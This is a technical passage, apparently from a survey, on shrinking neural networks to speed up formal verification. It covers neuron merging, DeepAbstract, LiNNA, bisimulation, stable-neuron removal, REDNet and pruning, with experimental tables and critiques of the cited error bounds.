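Bassan and colleagues use the same merging step to explain image classifications. A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantees that no small change to the other pixels alters the predicted class. It is minimal if dropping any pixel would make it insufficient. The standard method starts with all the pixels and tries to drop them one at a time, calling a verifier at each step. An image with hundreds of pixels needs hundreds of queries, so even a modest saving per query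 makes a difference to the total time.

Their method runs each query on an abstract network first. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the method can remove the pixel, because the original network's scores lie within these ranges. Otherwise it extracts a counterexample. If the counterexample also changes the class in the original network, the method must keep the pixel. If not, the counterexample is spurious, and the method restores some neurons and repeats the query. A spurious counterexample shows that refinement is needed but does not determine which neurons to restore, whereas CEGAR-NN and NARv use scores to choose them. Each refined network must merge a subset of the neurons merged before, to guarantee that it is at least as precise as the previous one.

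The experiments used CORA as the verifier on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The next table gives the average time for a full explanation and the average number of pixels left in the explanation when the methods had to stop after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds.

| Images | Time, original network | Time, with abstraction | Pixels left, original network | Pixels left, with abstraction |
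|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The time fell by 41%, 36% and 56%. Two heuristics of similar or greater speed, Anchors and SIS, do not verify their explanations, and at most 25% of their explanations on any dataset were sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues also tested abstract networks of fixed size, which separates the effect of merging from that of refinement. On MNIST, keeping 10% of the neurons left 507 pixels, more than with the original network, because the bounds were too loose to drop many pixels. Keeping 50% left 286, the best result for a fixed size, and refinement reduced this to 204. On CIFAR-10, refinement made little difference, as a fixed network with 90% of the neurons left 311 pixels and the full method left 308. Surprisingly, removing a tenth of the neurons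 brought the number down from 449, and neuron count alone probably does not explain this.

All these comparisons use CORA with and without merging. CEGAR-NN lost its advantage when paired with a faster verifier, and the same could happen here, although the saving on traffic signs is larger than ARVerifier's gains with α,β-CROWN.

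## Can neurons be grouped by how they behave on data?

An interval network stays sound however its neurons are grouped, but a poor grouping gives useless bounds. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal chose their groups at random. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) proposed grouping neurons that behave alike on real inputs. Neurons, unlike program states, have no variables to compare, so the method compares their outputs on a set of sample inputs.

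### From recorded outputs to a smaller network

DeepAbstract works through the hidden layers from first to last. In each layer, it records the values each neuron produces on the sample inputs, then uses k-means clustering to divide the neurons into k clusters with similar values. In each cluster, it keeps the neuron nearest the centre as the representative, adds the other neurons' outgoing weights to the representative's, and deletes those neurons.

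If neurons a and b have almost equal values on the sample inputs, and a later neuron receives 2a + 3b, DeepAbstract can delete b and send 5a instead. Ashok and colleagues prove that merging neurons with equal values on every sample doesn't change the network's output on those samples. Unlike the maximum-weight rule, DeepAbstract doesn't change the incoming weights of the neuron it keeps, so the abstract network's output can be too high on one input and too low on another.

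One layer at a time, DeepAbstract uses binary search to look for the smallest number of clusters that keeps the network's accuracy above a threshold the user sets. The search may miss this number unless fewer clusters always mean lower accuracy, which need not be true.

### A small error on the data, a large one elsewhere

Suppose a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1.4x), the allowed inputs range from 0 to 1, and b has an outgoing weight of 3. If all the samples lie between 0 and 0.05, the two neurons differ by at most 0.02 on them, so replacing b with a changes the next weighted sum by at most 3 · 0.02 = 0.06. But at x = 1 the neurons differ by 0.4 and the error is 1.2, which is 20 times the largest possible error on the samples.

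A verifier that has only the neurons' proved ranges, 0 to 1 for a and 0 to 1.4 for b, has to allow for an even larger error of 3 · 1.4 = 4.2, because the ranges do not rule out a = 0 together with b = 1.4. This combination is impossible because both neurons depend on the same x, but the ranges do not capture this dependence.

The incoming weights give a better bound here. They differ by 0.4 and x is at most 1, so the neurons differ by at most 0.4, which gives the exact maximum error of 1.2. In general, if the incoming weights of two neurons differ by at most δ, their weighted sums differ by at most δ times the sum of the absolute incoming values, plus any difference in bias. In a layer with hundreds of active inputs, that sum can be large, which makes the bound loose.

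A narrower query also lowers the error bound. If x lies between 0.04 and 0.06, interval reasoning bounds the error at 0.132, and the true maximum is 0.072.

### Carrying the errors to the output

To say anything about the original network, one needs a number ε for each deleted neuron such that the neuron never differs from its representative by more than ε on any allowed input. The errors can then be followed layer by layer. If each neuron p in one layer is off by at most eₚ, the weighted sum of a neuron q in the next layer is off by at most

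Σₚ |w(p,q)| · eₚ.

ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the output of q is off by no more than this. If the tool has also replaced q, q's own ε is added to the bound. Repeating this calculation through the last layer gives a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs.

Ashok and colleagues use the same idea to lift a proof from the abstract network to the original. They run DeepPoly, a verifier that computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, on the abstract network. They then recompute the bounds layer by layer, widening each representative's bounds by its ε. In their example, the abstract network's score lies between 5 and 13 for the first class and between 0 and 4 for the second, so the first class always scores higher. After widening, the first score is at least 5 − 2ε and the second at most 4 + ε. The proof carries over if 5 − 2ε > 4 + ε,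 which holds when ε is below 1/3.

This argument has a serious gap, because Ashok and colleagues measure ε on the samples but treat it as valid for every perturbed input in their proof of the lifting theorem. They define ε as the Euclidean distance between the two neurons' lists of values. If the neurons differ by 0.02 on each of 100 samples, ε is 0.2. This is ten times the difference on any one sample, but only half the true maximum difference of 0.4 in the example above.

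The lifting formula also fails when merged neurons have outgoing weights of opposite sign. If the weights are 3 and −3, they add up to zero, so the formula gives an error bound of zero. But the original network computes 3a − 3b, which can be as large as 3ε.

Both problems can be fixed. A verifier can bound the difference between a neuron and its representative over all allowed inputs, and the formula can count |w| · ε separately for each deleted neuron. The lifted proofs would then be valid, but there would probably be fewer of them because the error terms would be larger.

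### Measured reductions and lifted proofs

Ashok and colleagues tested DeepAbstract on MNIST classifiers and allowed accuracy on test images to fall by at most 1%. The table shows the results for networks with six hidden layers.

| Neurons per layer | Share removed | Neurons left | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | 283 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 520 | 0.10% |
| 200 | 30.2% | 838 | 0.10% |
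| 300 | 39.9% | 1,082 | 0.20% |
| 1,000 | 61.7% | 2,298 | 0.01% |

These reductions were measured on the test set and imply nothing about other inputs. The smaller networks were faster to verify. For the widest network, DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original but finished in under 21 minutes on the abstract network. Such a proof covers only the abstract network, so it is useful if that network replaces the original in practice.

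The lifting experiment used 200 images and a network with 300 neurons per layer. DeepPoly alone proved the original network robust for 197 of the images in 48 minutes.

| Neurons removed from layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Share removed | Proofs lifted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
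| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

In the best case, lifting cut the time by a quarter but verified two fewer images. Clustering and lifting took only 18 seconds, so verification took almost all the remaining time.

The error bounds grow quickly. In the last row, DeepPoly still proved the abstract network robust for 196 images, but none of these proofs could be lifted. Removing 25 more neurons from layer 3 eliminated the last 63 lifted proofs, probably because an error in an early layer passes through more weights before reaching the output. On a network of the same size, the accuracy threshold had allowed DeepAbstract to remove 39.9% of the neurons, more than twice as many as could be removed while still lifting proofs. Even the 195 lifted proofs depend on unproved values of ε.

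### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

In the example above, b is always exactly 1.4 times a, but clustering can only replace b with a itself. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) removes this restriction. Its tool, LiNNA, keeps some neurons in each layer, called the basis, and replaces each of the others with a weighted sum of basis neurons.

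In LiNNA's example, a neuron has outgoing weights (1, 2), and two basis neurons have outgoing weights (−1, 3) and (−2, 1). Suppose the neuron's output is close to 0.5 times the first basis neuron's output plus 1 times the second's. LiNNA deletes the neuron and adds 0.5 · (1, 2) to the first basis neuron's outgoing weights and 1 · (1, 2) to the second's, which gives (−0.5, 4) and (−1, 3). Clustering is the special case where a single basis neuron, with a coefficient of 1, replaces each deleted neuron. In LiNNA, the same basis neuron can help replace many others, so fewer neurons need to remain.

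LiNNA finds the coefficients by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between a neuron's recorded values and those of its replacement. For a and b, any sample with x > 0 gives the coefficient 1.4, which makes the replacement exact for every input, although real neurons are rarely related so simply.

Finding the best basis of a given size is NP-complete, so Chau and colleagues offer two approximations. The greedy method repeatedly drops the neuron whose removal increases the fitting error least. The faster method keeps the neurons whose values vary most. On an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the greedy method took 47 seconds on average and the faster one about 1.5, while DeepAbstract took 183. The faster method was slightly less accurate on MNIST and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10. Because it evaluates each neuron separately, it can keep two nearly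 identical neurons if both vary a lot.

### LiNNA's error bound

Chau and colleagues prove that the outputs of the two networks differ by at most

b(1 − aᴸ⁻¹)/(1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

L is the number of layers, including input and output. λ is an upper limit on how much the activation function can magnify a difference, and equals 1 for ReLU. ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any weight matrix, ε is the largest replacement error, and η measures how strongly the replacements pass on errors from earlier layers.

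The bound grows exponentially with depth. With ‖W‖ = 2 and η = 1, it is 80ε for three hidden layers and 2,186ε for six. As printed, η is also too small in some cases, because it depends on the sum of the coefficients. Coefficients of 10 and −10 cancel in that sum, even though they can magnify earlier errors.

The theorem covers only inputs for which ε is valid. If ε comes from a finite dataset, the bound applies only to that dataset, where one could instead run both networks and compare their outputs.

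Chau and colleagues also checked whether the measured errors hold for new images. They removed 30% of the neurons from an MNIST network and divided each neuron's error on test images by its largest error on the images used to build the abstraction. The geometric mean of this ratio was very small, so the replacements usually worked well. But for some neurons the ratio exceeded 1 on at least one image, so an ε taken from data can fail even on ordinary test images. A verifier also has to cover inputs chosen to make the error as large as possible.

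### Weights or activations?

Chau and colleagues call a grouping syntactic if it compares neurons' weights and semantic if it compares their values on data. They tested two syntactic methods. One was Prabhakar's δ-bisimulation (2022), which merges neurons whose incoming weights and biases differ by at most δ. The other was LiNNA run on weights instead of activations.

On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, DeepAbstract and the activation-based version of LiNNA generally preserved accuracy better than two weight-based methods, bisimulation and the weight-based version of LiNNA. Bisimulation did better than weight-based LiNNA when few neurons were removed, but worse when many were.

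Comparing activations has an advantage over comparing weights because neurons with different weights can behave identically. If p₁ and p₂ always have the same value, a neuron with incoming weights (1, 0) and another with (0, 1) give the same output, even though their weights are far apart. Combining weights linearly can also give the wrong output. Suppose one neuron's weights are the sum of two other neurons' weights, and those two neurons have weighted sums of 2 and −1. The first neuron outputs ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, but the outputs of the other two add up to 2 + 0 = 2. This may explain why LiNNA did worse than bisimulation on weights when few neurons were removed.

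Accuracy on test images is a natural measure for compression, but it favours methods that fit typical images. Verification depends on the worst allowed input, and similar weights help there because they limit the error on every input. Chau and colleagues did not connect LiNNA to a verifier, so their experiments do not show which way of grouping neurons leads to more proofs.

### Restoring neurons in LiNNA

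For LiNNA, a counterexample is an input that the original and the abstract network classify differently. LiNNA corrects it by restoring a deleted neuron and subtracting that neuron's contribution from the outgoing weights of the basis neurons. It also adjusts the restored neuron's incoming weights, because some neurons in the preceding layer may still be missing.

Chau and colleagues compare three ways to choose the neuron:

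- The difference-guided rule picks the neuron that differs most from its replacement at the counterexample.
- The gradient-guided rule also considers how the neuron affects the output.
- The look-ahead rule tries each deleted neuron in turn and picks the one that brings the output closest to the original's.

In the earlier three-neuron example, the look-ahead rule would have picked the second neuron, the best choice, which CEGAR-NN's score ranked last.

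They tested the rules on MNIST networks with half the neurons removed, using 1,000 misclassified images for each network. The look-ahead rule needed a median of only one or two restorations per image, but took about four seconds on average. The difference-guided rule needed the most restorations and took less than a second. It also produced the more accurate networks, perhaps because restoring more neurons helps on other images as well.

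Removing too many neurons at first even helped. For example, removing 90% and then restoring a tenth of the original neurons with the difference-guided rule gave higher accuracy than removing 80% directly. Chau and colleagues suggest that this is because the restorations respond to actual errors, while the first abstraction only fits the training data.

LiNNA's refinement, unlike CEGAR-NN's, does not keep the abstract network's output at or above the original network's. Restoring neurons brings the two networks closer on the images tested, but counterexamples may still exist even when no more are found.

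### Width and depth

Both tools remove a larger share of neurons from wider networks. On MNIST, LiNNA removed 80% of the neurons from networks with four layers of at least 400 neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for bisimulation. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, LiNNA removed about 50% from a network with six layers of 50 neurons and 70% from one with six layers of 200.

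Depth matters less. In networks with 100 neurons per layer, LiNNA's accuracy rose slightly as layers were added, while bisimulation's fell slightly and varied more. DeepAbstract removed 13% to 21% of the neurons from networks with three to six layers of this size, with no clear trend as depth increased.

Wide networks cannot always be reduced much without losing accuracy. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, accuracy stayed fairly stable until LiNNA had removed about 60% of the neurons, but this was not true of a CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 neurons per layer. Chau and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the networks' accuracy and size, since good fully connected networks are harder to train for CIFAR-10.

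### Combining data with proved bounds

LIVE Lab, the group behind both tools, lists no paper after LiNNA on its *Abstraction of Neural Network* project page. Others have since combined the two kinds of similarity. For example, ARVerifier scores similarity using both sampled values and incoming weights. It then merges the neurons by the maximum-weight rule, so an unrepresentative sample can make its abstraction loose but not unsound.

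Mukhopadhyay, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Learning DNN Abstractions using Gradient Descent*, replace the pairwise choice with a search over all groupings at once. They describe the construction of the abstract network with continuous parameters, which they adjust by gradient descent. These parameters also allow more general abstractions than earlier methods. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues aim to avoid a series of bad refinements, each based on a single spurious counterexample. They state that the search never gets restricted to poor abstractions, which is a strong claim because gradient descent can itself settle on a local optimum.

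*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces curved activation functions with functions made of straight pieces. It bounds each replacement's error over the allowed inputs and combines these bounds in a weighted sum to bound the error at the output. Choosing the approximations then becomes a knapsack problem, with the goal of minimizing the total error bound. The same calculation could be used to choose which neurons to delete, given a proved ε for every possible replacement, although the method itself does not merge neurons.

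Ladner and Althoff say that DeepAbstract keeps 80–90% of the neurons once formal bounds are required, which fits the lifting results above. Their own interval-bias method, which uses proved ranges instead of samples, kept only 5–15% on three MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, and CORA still verified every image. The comparison is not quite fair to DeepAbstract, which builds one abstract network for all images, while Ladner and Althoff generally build a new one for each query.

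How much the method shrinks a network depends strongly on the size of the perturbation. On a ReLU network with six layers of 200 neurons, it kept 29% of the neurons for a perturbation of 0.001 and 56% for 0.005. The tolerance, which limits how far a merged neuron's range may extend from a common value, made little difference. At a perturbation of 0.005, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the share of neurons kept only from 55.0% to 56.2%. For ReLU networks the common value is zero, so nearly all the merged neurons must have been at or very close to zero on every allowed input.

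## When can neurons be merged with no error at all?

The merging methods described so far lose some precision, so they need a rule or an error bound to keep proofs valid. Some merges leave the output exactly as it was. Suppose two ReLU neurons have incoming weights (1, −2) and (3, −6), no biases, and outgoing weights of 2 and −1. With z = x₁ − 2x₂, they contribute

2·ReLU(z) − ReLU(3z) = 2·ReLU(z) − 3·ReLU(z) = −ReLU(z).

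One neuron with incoming weights (1, −2) and an outgoing weight of −1 can therefore replace both.

The calculation relies on the rule ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), which holds for every positive k. If z is positive, both sides equal kz, and otherwise both are zero. The rule fails for negative k, because when z is negative, ReLU(kz) is positive but k·ReLU(z) is zero. Any biases must have the same ratio as the weights.

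The maximum-weight rule loses precision even on such pairs. With outgoing weights of 2 and 1, the two neurons contribute 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), which is 5 at (1, 0). The rule gives 3·ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂), which is 9 at the same point. Dividing the second neuron's incoming weights by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 3 before the merge makes the result exact.

For a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, a few steps of this kind find the smallest equivalent network. The algorithm in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) removes neurons that contribute only a constant, merges those whose contributions are proportional, and drops any merged neuron whose outgoing weights sum to zero. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) notes that zero, constant and proportional neurons can occur in any feedforward network.

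### Bisimulation

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) extends exact merging to groups of neurons in several layers at once. It uses bisimulation, an idea from transition systems, which are models made of states and steps between them, like the abstract traffic light. Two states are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other and the resulting states are bisimilar too. The condition covers only one step, but by induction all later behaviour matches as well.

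For a network, Prabhakar divides each layer into groups. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two neurons q and r in the same group have the same activation function, the same bias, and the same total incoming weight from each group S in the preceding layer:

Σ w(p,q) = Σ w(p,r), with both sums over all p in S.

Prabhakar calls this total a pre-sum. In the paper's example, one neuron receives weights of 1 and 3 from two grouped neurons, and another receives 2 and 2. Both pre-sums are 4, so if the two grouped neurons always have the same value v, both later neurons receive 4v even though the individual weights differ.

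The reduced network, or quotient, has one neuron for each group. The weight from group S to group T is the pre-sum from S to any member of T, and the bias for T is the bias of any of its members. To prove that the output stays the same, suppose all neurons in each group of one layer have equal values. A neuron q in the next layer then receives the pre-sum from each group times that group's value, plus q's bias. Every other neuron in q's group receives the same amount, and so does the quotient neuron. This assumption holds for the input layer if each input forms its own group.

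To find the coarsest bisimulation, Prabhakar's algorithm first groups all neurons in a layer that share an activation function and a bias. It then finds a group whose members' pre-sums from some group in the preceding layer differ, splits it by those pre-sums, and repeats until no such group remains. It never separates neurons that a bisimulation could keep together, so the final grouping is the coarsest. The algorithm runs in O(n̂(m + n log n)) time, where n and m are the numbers of neurons and connections and n̂ is the number of neurons left after merging.

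As printed, the algorithm puts all the input neurons into one group and never splits it. The quotient would then match the original network only on input vectors whose coordinates are all equal. Starting with a separate group for each input neuron fixes this.

The coarsest bisimulation does not always give the smallest equivalent network. The neurons with weights (1, −2) and (3, −6) have different pre-sums, so the algorithm keeps both. A tool could find such pairs by working forwards from the first layer and rescaling each neuron's incoming weights and bias to a standard length before comparing them.

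A more serious limitation is that ordinary training almost never produces exact duplicates. When the inputs are kept separate, two neurons in the first hidden layer can share a group only if all their incoming weights and their biases are equal. If no such pair exists, every group in that layer has one member, and the same requirement then applies to the second layer. Prabhakar acknowledges that many networks have no bisimulation that merges many neurons, and reports no experiments. Exact duplicates occur in the networks that CEGAR-NN builds, because it copies neurons before merging them. Bisimulation would merge those copies and recover the original network.

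### Allowing small differences

Prabhakar therefore also defines the δ-bisimulation that Chau and colleagues tested, in which biases and pre-sums within a group may differ by up to δ. The quotient then depends on which member of each group supplies the weights, and there may be no coarsest grouping. For example, if neuron B is within δ of both A and C, but A and C are further apart than δ, B can merge with either one but all three cannot merge.

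The error bound grows from layer to layer. After k layers, not counting the input, the two networks' outputs differ by at most

b((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1), with a = λnw and b = λ(gM + 1)δ.

Here n is the number of neurons in the widest layer, w the largest absolute weight, g the largest number of groups in a layer, and M a limit on the neurons' values. As in LiNNA's bound, λ is 1 for ReLU. The paper prints (2/a)ᵏ, but its recursion gives (2a)ᵏ. It also estimates M from the size of the input alone, ignoring biases, which can make a neuron's value large even when every input is zero. M should therefore be a proved limit that covers both networks.

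Even with these corrections, the bound is too loose for most purposes. For a network shaped like the ACAS Xu networks, with layers of 50 neurons and a largest weight of 0.5, 2a is 50 and k is 7, so the bound is about 16 billion times b.

Computing the difference for a particular pair of networks can give a much smaller number. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) does this with reachability analysis, which encloses all the outputs that a set of inputs can produce. If the two networks' outputs never differ by more than ε, a proof that the reduced network's output stays below c − ε also proves that the original's stays below c. Xiang and Shao used this method to speed up verification of ACAS Xu. The analysis has to include the original network, so the computation is easiest to justify when one reduced network is used for many queries.

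### Neurons that never switch

Exact reductions are easier to find if the reduced network has to match the original only on certain inputs. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) call two networks locally equivalent on a set D if they return the same output for every input in D. Their tool, LEO, looks for stable neurons, whose weighted sums never change sign on D.

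If the sum is never positive, the neuron always returns zero, and LEO deletes it. This is a special case of Ladner and Althoff's interval biases, where the deleted neuron's range is [0, 0], so the bias interval has no width.

If the sum is never negative, ReLU has no effect and the neuron is a linear function of the preceding layer. When every neuron in a layer is always active, LEO can fold the layer into the next one, since

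W₂(W₁u + B₁) + B₂ = (W₂W₁)u + (W₂B₁ + B₂).

When only some of a layer's neurons are always active, LEO removes any always-active neuron whose incoming weights are a linear combination of those of the other always-active neurons. Suppose three such neurons compute x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1 and x₁ + x₂ + 3. The third equals the sum of the first two plus 1, so LEO can delete it, add its outgoing weights to those of the other two, and correct the next layer's biases. The printed algorithm has the wrong sign in this correction, but the proof has the right one. Unlike in LiNNA's weight-based version, the replacement is exact, because ReLU doesn't change the values of these neurons.

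In the toy network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), whether neurons can be removed without error depends on D. If D is the range from −1 to 2, both neurons switch between active and inactive, and neither can be removed. If D is the range from −1 to −0.5, the first neuron is always inactive and the second is always active, so the network reduces to y = −2x.

An unstable neuron can also be redundant. Suppose it feeds two always-active neurons with equal weights, and those two feed the output with weights 1 and −1. Its contributions cancel, so removing it changes the next layer but not the output. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, call this forward redundancy. To prove it, they give the verifier two copies of the later layers, one with the neuron and one without, and check whether any input makes their outputs differ.

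### How many neurons can go, and at what cost?

Ordinary training leaves few neurons that can be removed without changing the network's output on some possible input. Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, searched the 45 ACAS Xu networks for neurons that are always zero. They first ran each network on 20,000 random inputs and ruled out every neuron that was ever positive. For each of the remaining 1,069, they used Marabou to search for an input that activates it. Marabou proved that 535 were always inactive, found an activating input for 15, and timed out on the other 519.

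The proofs removed 4% of the hidden neurons on average and 29 of 300 in the best case. If all 519 undecided neurons were removable too, the total would still be below 8%. Each query had a four-hour limit, so the timeouts alone used 2,076 hours of computing. The reduction is not quite exact, because Marabou could not directly check whether a neuron could be nonzero. The queries tested whether it could reach 0.01, so a removed neuron might still take smaller positive values. Gokulanathan and colleagues tried other thresholds and found little difference.

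LEO replaces Marabou with a mixed-integer solver, which maximises and minimises each neuron's weighted sum. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam tested LEO on MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers, allowing every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. They varied the ℓ1 penalty, a training term that grows with the absolute size of the weights. Each row of the table averages results over 31 networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

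| ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy | Removed from layer 1 | Removed from layer 2 | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 385 s |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 | 456 s |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 | 421 s |

Without the penalty, LEO removed nothing from any of the 93 networks of three widths. A small penalty improved accuracy and let LEO remove about 15% of the neurons. According to Serra and colleagues, the penalty makes a neuron's weights orders of magnitude smaller than its bias, so the bias usually determines the sign. The time roughly quadrupled each time the width doubled.

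All the removed neurons were inactive. With the largest penalty, about 58 neurons in the second layer were always active, but their weights were linearly independent, so LEO kept them.

Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, reduced the computing time by solving one problem instead of a separate one for each neuron. The solver looks for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state (active or inactive) not yet seen for them. Each such input rules out some candidates, and once the solver proves that no such inputs remain, all the remaining candidates are stable. The median speed-up over LEO was 83-fold on MNIST and 183-fold on CIFAR-10. This made it feasible to handle networks of up to five layers of 100 neurons or two of 800, although many of the largest runs still hit the three-hour limit. On sufficiently large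 MNIST networks, they removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections with a penalty that did not reduce accuracy. Without a penalty, they again found almost nothing to remove.

As with LiNNA's errors, the neurons' behaviour on the training data did not always carry over to new images. About 32% of the neurons never switched on the MNIST training images, but roughly 1% of those did on test images.

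### Exact reduction for one query

A verification query usually covers only a small part of the input space, where far more neurons are stable. In Lahav and Katz's experiments on ACAS Xu, counting always-active neurons raised the removable share of neurons only from 4% to 4.2% over the full input range. They then divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, giving 32,768 regions. In an average region, a mixed-integer solver proved 67.3% of the neurons stable. On a random sample of 50 regions, adding verification queries brought the share to 70.2%. The network became completely linear in some regions, while in another the method could remove only 58% of the neurons.

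*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) uses this to shrink a network before each verification run. Deciding exactly whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard, so its tool, REDNet, uses CROWN, which quickly computes linear bounds on a graphics processor. Loose bounds may miss some stable neurons, but every neuron they identify as stable is stable.

REDNet also handles always-active neurons more effectively than LEO. The combined contribution of these neurons to the next layer is linear, so REDNet replaces them with one new neuron for each neuron in that layer. It adds a constant to each new neuron to keep it active, then subtracts the constant afterwards. REDNet works backwards from the last hidden layer, where the next layer is the small output layer. For LEO's MNIST networks, this would reduce the 58 always-active neurons to ten.

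On average, REDNet's networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs than the originals. α,β-CROWN became 1.5 times as fast on average and verified more properties within the same time limit. VeriNet verified 25.9% more properties, and PRIMA, an incomplete verifier, verified 60.6% more images. The speed-up for α,β-CROWN is much smaller than the reduction in size, probably because stable neurons need no case splits. Removing them reduces the work in each bound computation but leaves all the unstable neurons.

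With REDNet, N̄(x) = N(x) for every allowed input, so no counterexample is spurious and no refinement loop is needed. The equality also holds on every part of the allowed region, so the reduction stays valid through all the verifier's case splits. A query about a different region needs a new reduction. Multiplying weight matrices on a computer introduces rounding errors, so a counterexample that only just violates the property still needs a check on the original network.

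The most recent work gives up exactness to remove neurons that rarely switch. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks embedded in larger optimisation problems, where unstable neurons slow the solution for the same reason they slow verification. They report that ℓ1 penalties help, while dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can make the optimisation problem harder. Their method stabilises neurons that are almost always inactive or almost always active by shifting their biases, and merges neurons whose on-off patterns nearly coincide. On a chemical-engineering problem, it cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. A safety proof using such a network would also need a proven limit on how far its output can differ from the original's.

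## How do pruning and distillation differ from sound abstraction?

Engineers often shrink networks for reasons unrelated to verification, such as running them faster or fitting them on small devices. Pruning removes weights or neurons that seem to matter little, usually followed by retraining to recover lost accuracy. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Both are meant to give good accuracy on typical inputs, but neither limits how much the two networks' outputs can differ on the worst allowed input. A proof about the small network therefore doesn't, by itself, establish anything about the large one.

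Two lines are enough for a counterexample. For x between 0 and 1, let N be the large network and S the pruned one:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.99)

S(x) = ReLU(x)

The deleted neuron is zero on 99% of the inputs, and the average difference between the outputs is only 0.005. A test on 100 random inputs would find no difference about 37% of the time. A verifier can prove that S never exceeds 1.5, but N(1) = 2.

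As with DeepAbstract's smaller networks, this does not matter if the small network replaces the large one, because then only the small one needs a proof. If the large network stays in use and the small one serves as evidence about it, the proof must also bound the difference between them.

### Pruning a network before deployment

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, added pruning to the training process to make the final network easier to verify. They compared two methods. Weight pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Neuron pruning trains with a penalty that pushes each neuron's scaling factor towards zero, then deletes the neurons with the smallest factors. Both methods finish by retraining the network.

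Three tools (Marabou, MIPVerify and ERAN) had ten minutes per query to decide whether a perturbation of 0.1 could change an image's class. The table shows how many queries each tool solved, out of 19 for Marabou and 20 for the others, on an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
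| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| 25% of neurons pruned | 83 | 40,482 | 98.2% | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 50% of neurons pruned | 55 | 27,804 | 97.5% | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| 75% of neurons pruned | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Strong penalty, nothing pruned | 112 | 52,896 | 96.1% | 0 | 15 | 20 |

No tool solved any queries on the original network. With three quarters of the neurons removed, the tools solved most of them, but accuracy fell by about three points. Neuron pruning helped these tools more than weight pruning did, probably because deleting a neuron removes a ReLU, while deleting weights usually leaves the number of ReLUs unchanged. For a version of ERAN that only computes bounds, weight pruning helped more, cutting the average time from 2.12 to 0.23 seconds, compared with 0.40 for neuron pruning.

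The last row suggests that much of the gain came from the training penalty. Guidotti and colleagues found that MIPVerify's solver had less than a quarter as many on-off variables for the penalised network as for the weight-pruned one. They attribute this to the tools dropping any ReLU whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. Deleting such neurons is exact, like LEO's removal of inactive neurons.

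A solved query can end in a counterexample, so easier verification did not mean a more robust network. Under a standard gradient attack, the robustness score fell from 0.322 for the original network to 0.170 for the one with 27 neurons. Heavy pruning also caused numerical problems. Marabou sometimes reported immediately that no counterexample existed, and Guidotti and colleagues counted those queries as unsolved. With half the neurons pruned from a network of 224, ERAN solved one query and the other tools solved none, so the method needed very aggressive pruning even at this size.

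Later work has tried to keep pruned networks both accurate and provably robust. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) reports pruned networks that match the original in both standard and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) introduces CACTUS, which trains a network together with a randomly pruned version of it. With 50% or 70% of the weights pruned, CACTUS beat two earlier pruning methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in every comparison but one. In that one, its certified accuracy was 96.02% and the best was 96.21%. Without pruning, SABR, an existing training method, did better than CACTUS.

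### The ε argument

If the large network N stays in use, the argument from approximate bisimulation applies to any smaller network S. When their outputs differ by at most ε on every allowed input, a proof that S never exceeds c − ε also proves that N never exceeds c, because

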